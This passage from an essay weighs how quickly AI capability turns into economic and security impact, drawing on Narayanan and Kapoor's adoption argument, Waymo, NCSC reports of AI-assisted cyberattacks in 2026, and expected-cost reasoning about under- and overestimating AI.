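times as much work as before. If *s* is 50%, that is twice as much, and if *s* is 90%, ten times as much. A firm with ten workers and no extra customers would then need only one of them, although the machine can't fully replace anybody. If cheaper work attracted ten times as many customers, the firm would keep all ten.

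People may also have to check the machine's work. If the machine takes a tenth of the original hours and checking takes a fifth, the gain falls from tenfold to 1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or about 3.3 times. Mistakes unlike a person's probably make checking slower, because the checker can't concentrate on the places where a colleague would go wrong. Being like a person can therefore affect how useful a machine is, even if it isn't necessary.

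### How quickly does capability turn into impact?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. They argue that adoption limits how quickly AI has an impact, and that adoption will often take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

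Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and changing nothing else. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around electric power, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

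"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. It treats power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, as a more useful subject than intelligence, and its case doesn't depend on machines lacking real intelligence. Its objection can therefore be included in the argument from effects, as an explanation of why access and scale usually grow slowly. It counts against predicting next year's economy directly from a test result.

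Driverless cars fit their account well. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and 17 years later a regulator could still take the cars off the freeways within a day.

Cyberattacks fit less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's impact lags behind its capability. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. On 22 September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Impact seemed to be lagging at that point. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

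In September, the NCSC's Dave Chismon had given a reason to expect this when he said that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital has to make sure a new security program won't shut down its equipment. Criminals need nobody's approval, and if one attempt fails they can try elsewhere. Adoption may be slower when mistakes would harm the user than when they would harm somebody else.

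This evidence is also limited, because a "marked rise" doesn't measure damage. The NCSC also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. The change seems to have come mainly from scale, as with the loan program. We can't tell from this how soon criminals will be able to do what the Astra models did in the institute's test.

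### What each mistake costs

People who wrongly deny that a machine has an ability are likely to be unprepared for its effects. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, who attributes the danger to weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long" and that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap". A company director who thinks that AI only predicts the next word, and so can't be much of a threat, has an excuse to put off fixing these weaknesses.

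The director doesn't have to be convinced about AI to see that this is a mistake. Suppose the repairs cost £1 million and would prevent a loss of £20 million if attackers really had the ability. The repairs are worth making if the probability that attackers have it is above 5%, so someone who is 90% sure that the warnings are hype should still pay. The same calculation can justify doing nothing, since repairs that cost £15 million would be worth making only if the probability were above 75%.

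The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that institutions expecting machines to become like us before they surpass us may wait for a stage that never arrives and be caught off guard by the change. For example, a government that planned to act once AI could do everything an ordinary person can might still be waiting while a model that miscounts coffee mugs breaks into networks.

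Denial can also deprive people of benefits. If Waymo's comparison is even roughly right, keeping its cars off city streets on the grounds that they have no real understanding would lead to more injuries.

People who wrongly credit a machine with an ability may rely on it when they shouldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Staff who trust such a program may also stop looking for the signs themselves.

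A high success rate doesn't by itself justify dropping a human check. If dropping the check saves £5 a case, and each error that gets through costs £10,000, dropping it pays only if the machine makes an uncaught error in fewer than one case in 2,000. A program that is right 99% of the time is wrong in one case in 100, which is far too often, even if the program is more accurate than most of the staff. The error rate also has to be measured on the kind of cases the machine will handle.

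In *Science fiction and science reality in computing*, Dijkstra also complained that people expected miracles from computing and made unrealistic plans. He predicted that when the plans failed, they would dismiss the whole subject as quackery. If he was right, overrating machines can later lead people to underrate them.

Some precautions are worth taking whether people are underestimating AI or overestimating it. An organisation that repairs old weaknesses and keeps staff who can work without AI will be better off if AI turns out to be very capable at cyberattacks or unreliable as an assistant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, while the NCSC thinks an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents could be only months away, but both recommend investing in resilience.
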